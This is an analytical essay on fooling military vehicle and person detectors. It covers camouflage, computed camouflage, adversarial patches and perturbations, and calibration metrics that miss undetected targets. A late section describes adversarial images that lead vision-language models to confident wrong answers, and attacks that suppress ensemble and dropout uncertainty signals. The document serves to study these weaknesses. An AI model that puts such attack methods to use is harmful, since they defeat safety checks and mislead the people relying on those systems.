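Engineers who test vehicles already rely on machines classifying dummies as people. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) describes trials in which a mannequin with a movable head stood in for a pedestrian. The car's vision system detected the mannequin's face and used it to judge whether the mannequin was looking at the car. The result may not carry over to a mannequin in a trench, because a drone sees it from above and less of its body may be visible.

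US Army researchers Yu and Chopra made a similar substitution with vehicles. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, they used 1/35 scale plastic models in place of real Bradleys and mortar carriers to study how changes in a vehicle's appearance degrade a network's performance. This assumes that a scale model is a fair substitute for the vehicle, at least in a photograph, but the study was not designed to compare a replica's score with the original's. The Army could make that comparison at full size, since it has real Bradleys and portable copies of them. Filming the two side by side would give a first measurement of $l$.

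## What camouflage and disruptive paint do to a detector

A camouflage net or disruptive paint covers or breaks up the features of a real vehicle that a network associates with a tank, whereas a decoy supplies those features. Camouflage seldom gives the network strong evidence for another label, and a detector, unlike a plain classifier, has the option of reporting nothing.

Some detectors have an explicit "background" label. Suppose one computes logits of 4 for truck, 1 for tank and 2 for background for part of a picture. Softmax gives "truck" a confidence of 0.84. A net then hides the cab and wheels, and the truck logit falls to 1. "Background" now gets 0.58, while "truck" and "tank" get 0.21 each. Both are below a cut-off of 0.3, so the detector draws no box. To cause a confident error, such as "tank" at 0.8, the net would also have had to raise the tank logit from 1 to about 3.7. A net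 that only hides things won't do that, but a canvas frame that gives the truck the outline of a tank might.

The confidence cut-off also affects what an analyst sees. If a camouflage net lowers the confidence in "truck" to 0.4, a system with a cut-off of 0.3 still shows a low-confidence truck detection, while one with a cut-off of 0.5 shows nothing.

### Why calibration does not register a missed vehicle

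Suppose a detector is tested on 100 vehicles in the open. It reports 90 boxes, all at confidence 0.9, and 81 are right. When the vehicles are covered with nets, it reports 30 boxes, all at confidence 0.9, and 27 are right. The detector is perfectly calibrated in both tests, because 90% of its boxes are right, but with the nets on it finds 27 vehicles instead of 81.

Calibration metrics don't count missed vehicles because they compare confidence only with the precision of the reported boxes. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains that evaluators use precision because they can't calculate ordinary accuracy. Although they can count the objects a detector missed, they can't count the times it correctly saw only background. Lane asks how many non-objects an empty image contains, and mentions false alarms per empty image as a substitute measure, which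 doesn't count missed vehicles either.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call the usual form of calibration local because it covers only the boxes a detector reports. Global calibration covers every place in the picture where a box could be. It treats a place without a box as a confidence of 0 that an object is there, so a missed tank counts as the largest possible error.

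Their simplest global measure adapts the Brier score. If $p$ is a box's confidence, the quadratic global calibration score is

$$\text{QGC}=\sum_{\text{right boxes}}(1-p)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong boxes}}p^2+\text{number of missed objects}.$$

For the vehicles in the open, the right boxes contribute 0.81, the wrong boxes 7.29 and the missed vehicles 19, for a total of 27.1. Under nets the total is 75.7, and 73 of those points come from missed vehicles. (Lower is better, and the score is a sum, so it grows with the size of the test.)

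*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses two simpler rates that also distinguish the tests: the false negative rate (the share of real targets the detector misses) and the false discovery rate (the share of reported boxes that are wrong).

| Measure | In the open | Under nets |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles correctly found | 81 | 27 |
| Detection ECE | 0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 10% | 10% |
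| False negative rate | 19% | 73% |
| Quadratic global calibration score | 27.1 | 75.7 |

A metric can include missed objects in its formula and still fail to penalize them. Conde and colleagues also propose a binned measure, the expected global calibration error, which adds missed objects to the top confidence bin when computing precision. As written, the formula then multiplies the gap in that bin by the number of boxes in it. With their 15 bins, the top bin starts at about 0.93. No box in this example reaches it, so the error is zero in both tests. The error would also be zero if a camouflage net removed every box.

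The Brier score has a similar problem. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) notes that a score computed over reported boxes alone leaves out missed objects, while one computed over all boxes and all real objects improves when a detector scatters very low-confidence boxes over empty ground. It therefore computes the score over real objects only. That version would register the nets but not a decoy, because it ignores false boxes.

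For camouflage, reporting the false negative rate and an ordinary calibration error separately is probably more useful than any combined score. A combined score can rise because the detector's confidence is wrong or because it finds fewer vehicles, and these problems need different fixes. But calculating the false negative rate requires knowing how many vehicles were present, so testers can do it on a range but an army can't do it when looking at enemy territory.

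Lowering the cut-off may recover some of the hidden vehicles. Suppose that in the test with nets, a lower cut-off adds 100 boxes at confidence 0.4, and 40 of them correctly mark vehicles the detector had missed. The detector now finds 67 vehicles, but analysts have 60 more false boxes to check. It is still perfectly calibrated, as it was when it found 81 vehicles and when it found 27.

### Altered models and real nets

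Tests of physical camouflage don't all measure the same kind of error. In their 2022 tests for the US Army's engineers, Yu and Chopra photographed their altered scale models of the Bradley and the mortar carrier with a smartphone and found that their networks performed worse. Their summary gives no figure for the drop and does not mention confidence. They used a classifier, which labels every image, so their tests provide evidence about wrong labels but little about missed detections.

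Real nets can also cause wrong labels if the vehicle stays in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected 303 photographs of real military vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were usually still obvious. The main difficulty was telling seven vehicle types apart, because six of them have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. Detectors trained on bare vehicles did much worse on these photographs.

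Stein and colleagues measured this with mean average precision. To compute average precision for one label, evaluators rank the boxes from most to least confident and average the precision as the share of real objects found increases. Objects the detector never finds count as zero. In the example of the 100 vehicles, average precision would fall from about 0.73 to 0.24. The metric therefore falls both when a detector misses a vehicle and when it calls a Leopard 2 an M1A2, and it doesn't show how confident the detector was in the wrong label.

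A drone far overhead captures a vehicle in fewer pixels than a photographer standing next to a howitzer would, so a netted vehicle is more likely to blend into the ground. The military consequences also differ, because a system that mistakes one kind of tank for another may still direct a strike at a real tank, while a system that misses the tank will not.

### Camouflage designed by a model

Other researchers have used computers to design camouflage specifically to defeat detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-generating model to repaint a whole vehicle in a photograph. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work.

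They train the model in two stages. In the first it learns to give a vehicle the colours and textures of a reference area while preserving its shape. The reference can be the ground right around the vehicle, or something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a highway. The second choice suits a moving vehicle better, since nobody can repaint a truck at every bend in the road. In the second stage, the model also learns to make a particular detector give the vehicle the label "background". The penalty for this is the cross-entropy

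$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log p_{\text{background}},$$

which is smallest when the detector is certain that nothing is there.

The table gives average precision in per cent. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the real one by at least half. The aerial pictures show cars in New Zealand at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. The everyday photographs come from COCO, a standard collection.

| Detector and pictures | Unaltered | Matched to surroundings | Matched to the scene |
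|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, aerial | 98.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| ViTDet, aerial | 97.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, everyday | 85.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| ViTDet, everyday | 91.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

In the aerial set, the detectors must have missed cars, given them scores too low to stand out from false boxes, or placed the boxes badly. They can't have confused types of vehicle, because the set labels only cars. Covering the whole vehicle also seems to matter, since two patch methods that Fang and colleagues tested on the same pictures left Faster R-CNN at 89.2% and 96.5%.

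The camouflage also worked on models it was not designed against. Aerial camouflage computed on Faster R-CNN reduced ViTDet to 33.7% and two YOLO detectors to 32.3% and 19.3%. Fang and colleagues also asked general-purpose models that take pictures and text whether a vehicle was present, and the camouflage cut the models' accuracy on the aerial pictures from 96.3% to 10.7%. A second model of a different kind may therefore be a poor safeguard against such camouflage.

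In a physical test, Fang and colleagues 3D-printed small models of cars and scenes, projected images onto them and photographed the result with a phone. The detector's confidence stayed almost the same as on the original files when they projected ordinary images, but clearly fell when they projected the camouflage. This is direct evidence about confidence, and it suggests that the camouflage leads to low-confidence or missed detections. However, the test used only projected light and small models. The method also doesn't represent the vehicle in three dimensions, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail from another angle.

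*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB and their colleagues, describes a pattern closer to ordinary military cloth. The method scatters 256 points over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed palette. Every pixel in effect takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular splinters. A computer then moves the points, without changing their colours, to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present.

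The tests used computer-rendered people, not vehicles, and nobody has yet printed the cloth. They included a good control, random splinter patterns in the same colours. With the "Night 1" palette, average precision was 0.70 for people in random patterns and 0.26 for people in computed ones. With the other four palettes, it was 0.59 to 0.65 for random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 for computed ones. Most of the effect therefore comes from the arrangement of the splinters. With the roof decals of Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, an ordinary marking accounted for much of the apparent success against some detectors. The computed patterns also worked on other YOLO detectors, with an average drop of 0.37.

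The Fraunhofer researchers conclude that their patterns significantly reduce confidence. But their tables report average precision, so readers can only infer the size of that reduction. Average precision would also fall if a detector confidently labelled a person as something else.

Both methods were also built to lower scores. Fang and colleagues trained theirs to make the detector answer "background", and the Fraunhofer team minimised confidence in "person". Their results show that a designer who wants a missed detection can often get one, at least in image files, but not how often an ordinary camouflage net causes one. A designer who wanted a confident wrong label would train for that instead.

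### Stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold stripes began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling leaf shapes. Both extend over the wheels and tyres. The British navy used similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

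Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. One of these drones, the US-made Hornet, costs a reported $6,000. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further guidance. That would let one operator supervise several drones, but the operator may never look closely at a truck the software has not flagged.

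Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from the training pictures would affect a detector. He added that military systems need narrow target lists, because a detector trained on military buses shouldn't mistake school buses for them. A detector that generalises less is safer for civilians but probably also easier to defeat with paint.

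Out-of-distribution images can receive high or low confidence scores. Hein and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers can label unfamiliar images with high confidence. A detector is more likely to ignore an unfamiliar object, because training teaches it to treat most of each image as background. Newdick also expects either no positive identification or a score below the threshold for a strike. Humphreys likewise suggests in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that an AI "may not realize what it is looking at". These are expert judgments about how detectors work, and none of these accounts includes a test on a striped truck. Newdick says the paint's effectiveness remains to be seen.

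*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, quotes a military blogger on the Russian side who thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In the same report, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, says the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal cameras. People can also spot a striped truck more easily than a green one.

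Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his units from burning the vehicles, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no details. The spokesperson also said that a human always authorises a strike.

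Kolesnyk and Humphreys may both be right. A pilot who sees a striped truck on a screen can hit it even if the software doesn't recognise the truck. If the paint works, it does so earlier, while software is searching a road that no person is watching. The striped trucks that Ukraine destroys are therefore poor evidence against the paint. A commander also has good reason to tell the enemy that the paint is useless.

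Russia had tried something similar with aircraft, putting tyres on the wings of its bombers from about August 2023. Observers suspected that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare an image of the target with a stored one. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" a plane. This is stronger than speculation because it describes how models behave, but Moore gave no error rates or confidence scores.

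### How long a paint scheme lasts

Humphreys expects any one design to be useful only briefly. Ukraine would retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, Russia would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. The swirling design may already be part of that cycle, but it may equally be a different unit's own idea.

Results from Stein and colleagues suggest that retraining may need fewer real photographs than Humphreys assumes. They used image-editing models to add camouflage to 360 pictures of bare vehicles. Training on the edited pictures as well as the real ones raised mean average precision by 20.1 points on real foliage and 14.4 on real netting. Covering parts of the vehicles with black bars instead helped less. Multi-spectral covers were harder to imitate, and the gain was only 4.4 points even after the editor was fine-tuned on 14 pairs of images. Stripes would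 probably be among the easier patterns to add, since they are easier to describe to an image editor than a multi-spectral cover, but Stein and colleagues did not test them.

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues estimates that, in response to an attack on an AI system, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Missed detections take longer to notice because the system keeps no record of a truck it didn't detect. Stripes partly undo this delay because people notice them at once and post pictures. A dull net that defeats the same detector might go unnoticed for much longer.

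A crew can easily change a hand-painted pattern, but a computed pattern is less flexible. When the Fraunhofer researchers kept the splinters in place but changed the palette, the patterns worked about as poorly as random ones. Even lightening one dark green until it was almost lime raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17. A unit that wanted new colours would have to compute a new pattern, and faded paint or a coat of dust might make the old one less effective.

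Retraining can also create new errors. Newdick notes that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. If the detector treats stripes as its best evidence of a Russian truck, it may report those objects with high confidence. Russia could then paint stripes on wrecks and sheds to use them as decoys.

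## How patches and perturbations produce confident errors

An attacker can compute a pattern for a particular network that, unlike a camouflage net, adds evidence for a label the attacker has chosen until the network's confidence in that label is close to 100%. How high the confidence rises depends largely on the attacker's goal.

### Many small changes in the same direction

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

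$$\epsilon m n.$$

Each change can be too small to notice, but the total grows with the number of pixels.

In a simple example, a linear classifier labels a 10,000-pixel picture of a bus as either "tank" or "not a tank". Its weights average 0.01 in absolute value, and the picture's score is −1. With two labels, softmax turns a score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so the probability of "tank" is 27%. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 steps out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score. Each change raises the score by only 0.0003 on average, but together they raise it by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. The score is now 2, and the classifier labels the picture "tank" with 88% confidence.

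Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is about 0.03 instead of 3, and the probability of "tank" moves by less than one percentage point. Ordinary sensor noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on pictures with random noise, but the networks still mislabelled 86% and 90% of attacked pictures, about the same share as a network trained without the noise.

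The same arithmetic applies to a patch, which changes fewer pixels by a larger amount. A patch covering 500 of the 10,000 pixels would have to change each one by 0.6 to move the score by 3. The patch would be visible to anyone, but it would have the same effect on the classifier.

Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found some support for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For 1,000 pictures in each of two datasets, they moved gradually from the original picture to its attacked version, and the logit of the wrong label rose in nearly a straight line (correlation above 0.9). The formula still can't predict the effect on a particular network, because the effective weights differ from one picture to another.

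### Where the attacker stops

If the logit rises steadily, the confidence depends on how far the attacker goes. These are the results for the bus:

| Change per pixel | Score | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.04 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.06 | 5 | 99% |

An attacker looking for the smallest change that alters the label stops just after 0.01. The classifier is then wrong with low confidence, and a system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would pass the image to an analyst. An attacker who continues to 0.03 produces a confident error. Published success rates often count both kinds of error as successes, so a high rate doesn't show that an attack would get past a confidence threshold.

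Carlini and Wagner made the choice explicit by including a margin, $\kappa$, in their attack. The attack tries to make the logit of the wrong label, $z_t$, exceed every other logit by at least that margin:

$$z_t-\max_{i\neq t} z_i\geq\kappa.$$

With $K$ labels, the confidence in the wrong one is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}.$$

With ten labels, a margin of 0 guarantees only 10% confidence, which occurs when all the labels tie. A margin of 3 guarantees 69%, and a margin of 5 guarantees 94%. Tests on CIFAR-10 in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) show roughly this pattern. Confidence in the wrong label was low with a margin of 0 and could approach 100% with larger margins, although it didn't rise consistently.

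An attacker who doesn't care about confidence may still want a large margin. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, attacked one and tested the altered pictures on the other. The share that also fooled the second network rose steadily with the margin and was close to 100% at a margin of about 20. An enemy who must compute a pattern on a substitute model therefore has good reason to aim well past the decision boundary, and a margin may also offset some of what a pattern loses in printing. However, the experiment counted only labels, so the second network may have been less confident than the first.

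### Why temperature scaling can't separate attacked pictures from real ones

Temperature scaling divides every picture's score by the same temperature $T$, so it cannot give different confidences to two pictures with the same score. Suppose the altered bus and a photograph of a real tank both have a score of 2. The classifier's confidence in "tank" is 88% for both without scaling, and 73% for both with $T=2$.

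With $T=2$, an attacker must change each pixel of the bus image by about 0.038 to reach a confidence of 0.8, up from 0.024 without scaling. But scaling also raises the score a real tank needs to reach 0.8, from about 1.4 to 2.8. Real tanks with scores in that range would now go to an analyst, while a determined attacker would make a slightly larger change.

Defensive distillation also uses temperature. It trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at the normal one, which makes the logits much larger. Older attacks failed against such networks, partly because the slope they followed became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Carlini and Wagner used an attack that avoided this problem, and it succeeded every time on both digits and CIFAR-10. The training temperature had no visible effect on how large a change the attack needed.

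Retraining can do more, because it changes the logits themselves. Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP on attacked pictures to keep both the relative scores and their overall strength close to those for clean pictures. This improved its uncertainty estimates under attack. Average accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 0.5% to 31% under a strong attack limited to one colour step, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 64% to 54%.

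### The first demonstrations

The first attack by Goodfellow and colleagues produced confident errors without a target confidence level. It makes one change of a fixed size, so it doesn't stop when the label flips. For the handwritten digits, the change was limited to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. Maxout networks, in the table below, were a leading design at the time.

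| Network and pictures | Attacked pictures mislabelled | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer classifier, digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training, digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

The single-layer classifier made the most errors but assigned them the lowest confidence. Adversarial training prevented most of the errors, but the remaining errors had an average confidence slightly above 0.8.

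Brown and colleagues computed their toaster sticker, which reached 99% confidence, to maximise the average probability of "toaster" over many scenes. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the same kinds of scene, and it fooled the networks far less often. A decoy maker who copies a real tank can expect at best roughly the score of a real tank, but a patch maker can compute a pattern that scores higher than the real object.

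Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended the idea to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it "rifle" from any direction, and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. When it didn't choose "rifle", the most common alternatives were the related labels "revolver" and "holster". It labelled a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso "espresso" in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31 and "baseball" in 10. These figures don't show how confident the classifier was.

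### Altered road signs and the confidence threshold

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) provide the most useful early figures in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, because they list the confidence for every photograph. They altered road signs with printed posters or stickers and photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. They attacked two networks and had full knowledge of both. One was trained on American signs and the other on German signs plus American stop signs.

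Their tables make it possible to count how many errors would pass a threshold of 0.8:

| Sign and alteration | Network | Wrong labels, out of 15 | Confidence in wrong labels | Wrong labels at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | American | 15 | 0.57–0.93 | 10 |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers | American | 11 | 0.21–0.70 | 0 |
| Stop sign, abstract art stickers | American | 15 | 0.37–0.79 | 0 |
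| Right-turn sign, faded arrow | American | 15 | 0.13–0.52 | 0 |
| Stop sign, abstract art stickers | German | 13 | 0.55–0.99 | 11 |

The attacks produced 69 wrong labels, but only 21 would have passed the threshold. The abstract art stickers fooled the American network in every photograph but produced no confident errors, while similar stickers computed for the German network produced 11. An attack's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how confident the resulting errors are. The German network was also more accurate on ordinary test pictures, at 95.7% against 91%, but with only two networks and different target labels, this isn't evidence that more accurate networks make more confident errors.

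Eykholt and colleagues changed only the arrow on the right-turn sign and kept the changes small to make them inconspicuous. The classifier mislabeled the sign in every photograph, but with at most 0.52 confidence. An enemy who wants changes that people overlook and a wrong label that passes a confidence threshold may have to compromise on one of them.

Distance also mattered in a test where stickers on a coffee mug were meant to make another network classify the mug as a cash machine. The network mislabelled the mug in all 14 photographs. Its confidence was above 0.8 in four of them, all taken from 20 inches away or less. In the photographs taken from farther away, its highest confidence was 0.70.

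Eykholt and colleagues also filmed stop signs from a moving car and classified every tenth frame. The poster caused the intended error in every sampled frame, and the art stickers caused it in 85% of frames for the American network and 88% for the German one. A system that took a majority vote over those frames would still have misclassified the signs.

### A faint pattern over military vehicles

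*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tests a perturbation on video of military vehicles. The video comes from a public dataset of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1 kilometre and more from the cameras, which recorded visible light by day and infrared by day and night.

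The attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, which the researchers judged hard for an untrained person to see. They trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each type of video and computed a separate pattern for each, using only the BMP-2 and the SUV. They then measured the detector's mean average precision on the other seven vehicles.

| Video | Without pattern | With pattern | Mean reduction | Median reduction |
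|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 78% |

The summary of the TNO paper gives a median reduction of more than 95%. The detailed results support that figure for daytime infrared but not for the other two kinds of video. In a separate test, a pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres also worked at other distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, with an average reduction of 89%.

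Two controls fit Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why small changes add up. Random noise of the same strength reduced precision by only 1%. A shuffled version of the computed pattern, with the same values in different places, reduced precision by 16%. Almost all of the original pattern's effect therefore depended on where each change was placed.

The pattern also had to be strong enough to work. In daytime infrared, the detector normally found 70% of the vehicles. It found 72% with changes of up to 4 steps, but only 4% with changes of up to 8.

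These were mostly missed detections, because van Lier and colleagues designed the pattern to make the detector report nothing. They note that related attacks can instead make a detector report objects that don't exist or mislabel real ones. An attacker with the same access might therefore be able to produce confident errors, but van Lier and colleagues didn't test this, and they report no confidence scores for wrong labels.

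An attacker would need both the detector's parameters and access to the video stream. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that an insider, a compromised software update or physical access during maintenance could make this possible, and they consider a successful attack unlikely but potentially severe. The attacker would also need the right pattern for the type of imagery. The pattern computed for daytime infrared reduced precision by 39% on night infrared and 29% on visible light, and the one for visible light had almost no effect on infrared. YOLOv3 is an old detector whose scores were modest even before the attack, so the results may not carry over to better detectors.

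### Patches for infrared cameras

An enemy without access to a thermal camera's video stream has to change how much heat radiation a surface appears to give off to fool the camera. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a patch built from 24 units whose emissivity (how readily a surface gives off heat radiation) changes with a small voltage. Each unit can look cooler or warmer to the camera without changing temperature, so the wearer can switch patterns to suit the surroundings.

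They tested it on people, not vehicles. In one comparison on image files, a pattern made for cities lowered a YOLOv5 detector's confidence in a person from 0.42 to 0.13, and one made for open country lowered it from 0.39 to 0.21. Their physical tests used a detection threshold of 0.3, so drops of this size turn a detection into a miss. The table shows how often people wearing a patch escaped detection outdoors. Some patches were fixed patterns of aluminium foil and insulating tape, and others used the switchable device.

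| Patch and pattern | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 82% | 53% |
| Foil, open-country pattern | 91% | 31% |
| Foil, city pattern | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable, open-country pattern | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable, city pattern | 69% | 56% |

Matching the pattern to the background clearly helps, but the switchable patch did worse than foil when each had the right pattern, especially in the city. The detector mattered even more. On image files, the patch succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5, 50% against DETR, a transformer-based detector, and 24% against YOLOv8. A vehicle would be a different problem because it has a hot engine and exhaust and far more surface to cover.

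The researchers in both infrared experiments, like those in the camouflage studies, tried to hide something, so neither experiment is evidence that infrared detectors resist confident errors.

### Models that answer in words

Recent attacks on vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in sentences, are designed to produce a particular wrong answer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The attackers had no access to the models' inner workings.

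*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports similar results for GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. After an attack on a picture of a butterfly, models described a person resting in bed with cats. But another model, Seed-2.0, described one altered picture as a composite scene, and some other descriptions mentioned distortion. An analyst might treat such remarks as a sign of doubt, although they came without confidence scores.

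Other models have made the error even when they could compare the altered image with the original. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a computer-generated picture of a woman so that its internal representation matched that of a man. When shown the two pictures side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 answered confidently that they showed different people and cited their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking also confidently gave the wrong answer.

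These examples show wrong answers in confident language, but none includes a numerical confidence score for the wrong label. The closest recent numerical evidence is still the web-page experiment by Li and colleagues, which did not involve altered pictures. Researchers can also ask a model to rate its own confidence. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) prompted five older models to judge whether a picture matched a label and to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Such a rating is itself generated text and would need its own calibration test.

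Engineers can instead calculate a confidence from a model's internal values, but an attacker can manipulate that number too, even without changing the answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested seven such measures on four smaller models. Before the attack, the median probability that a right answer would score higher than a wrong one was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower in every case.

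## Whether a system can notice that it is being deceived

A wrong label at 0.95 confidence may do no harm if another part of the system flags the image as suspect. Engineers have proposed several signals, such as disagreement between networks or between two sensors. Each relies on an assumption about how deceptive images differ from ordinary ones, and an enemy can look for deceptions that violate it.

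### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. The networks usually agree about ordinary tanks but may differ on pictures unlike their training data. Suppose five networks output "tank" probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 for a striped truck. The average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.077. For a good dummy tank, the same networks might output 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, with a variance of 0.0002. A system that checks the variance would send the truck to an analyst but accept the dummy, because all five networks learned the features that the dummy copies.

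A Bayesian network applies a similar idea within one model. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values and averages the predictions over that range. The exact calculation is impractical, so engineers often approximate it with dropout. They run the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and measure how much its answers vary.

These methods can catch attackers who don't expect them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* describes an early dropout detector that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and falsely flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Later researchers designed an attack that also reduced the variance, and it got past the detector 98% of the time, although it needed large changes to the pictures.

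The paper's experiments attacked only the uncertainty estimates. The most effective attack pushed every prediction towards the label that the networks already favoured on average. With changes of up to 8 colour steps out of 255, the attacks cut the variance of a five-network ensemble to about one millionth, and that of networks trained with dropout to about one ten-thousandth.

A second test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, which show objects the networks had no labels for. Before the attack, rejecting the most uncertain pictures removed mainly the unfamiliar ones. As the attack on the unfamiliar pictures grew stronger, the methods began to reject familiar pictures first. Ensembles were the least robust method overall, though an ensemble of more than five networks might do better. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in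 a Bayesian network for handwritten digits, where small changes undermined its ability to spot unfamiliar pictures.

All these attackers could alter pixels, which a decoy maker can't do. But if a decoy already makes every network in the ensemble classify it as a tank, its maker doesn't also need to attack the variance.

### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors estimate how unlike the training data a picture is. Some compare its internal features with those of stored training pictures. Others use the logits, for example by calculating an energy:

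$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and bus give "tank" a confidence of 0.84 and an energy of −4.17. Logits of 1, −1 and −2 give the same confidence but an energy of −1.17. The higher energy means that the picture provides little evidence for any of the labels, which the confidence score doesn't show.

A striped truck might produce weaker logits because few training pictures show such paint, and its energy could then mark it as unusual. The system may still miss the truck if it calculates energy only for objects it has already drawn a box around. A faithful dummy tank has nearly the same features and logits as a real tank, so its energy and its distance from the stored pictures look normal.

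*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one network. The first is a version of the energy. The second estimates how small a change to the network's features would erase the top label's lead. The third measures how much the predictions change when the system flips or slightly crops the picture. An attack that leaves one signal normal may still disturb another.

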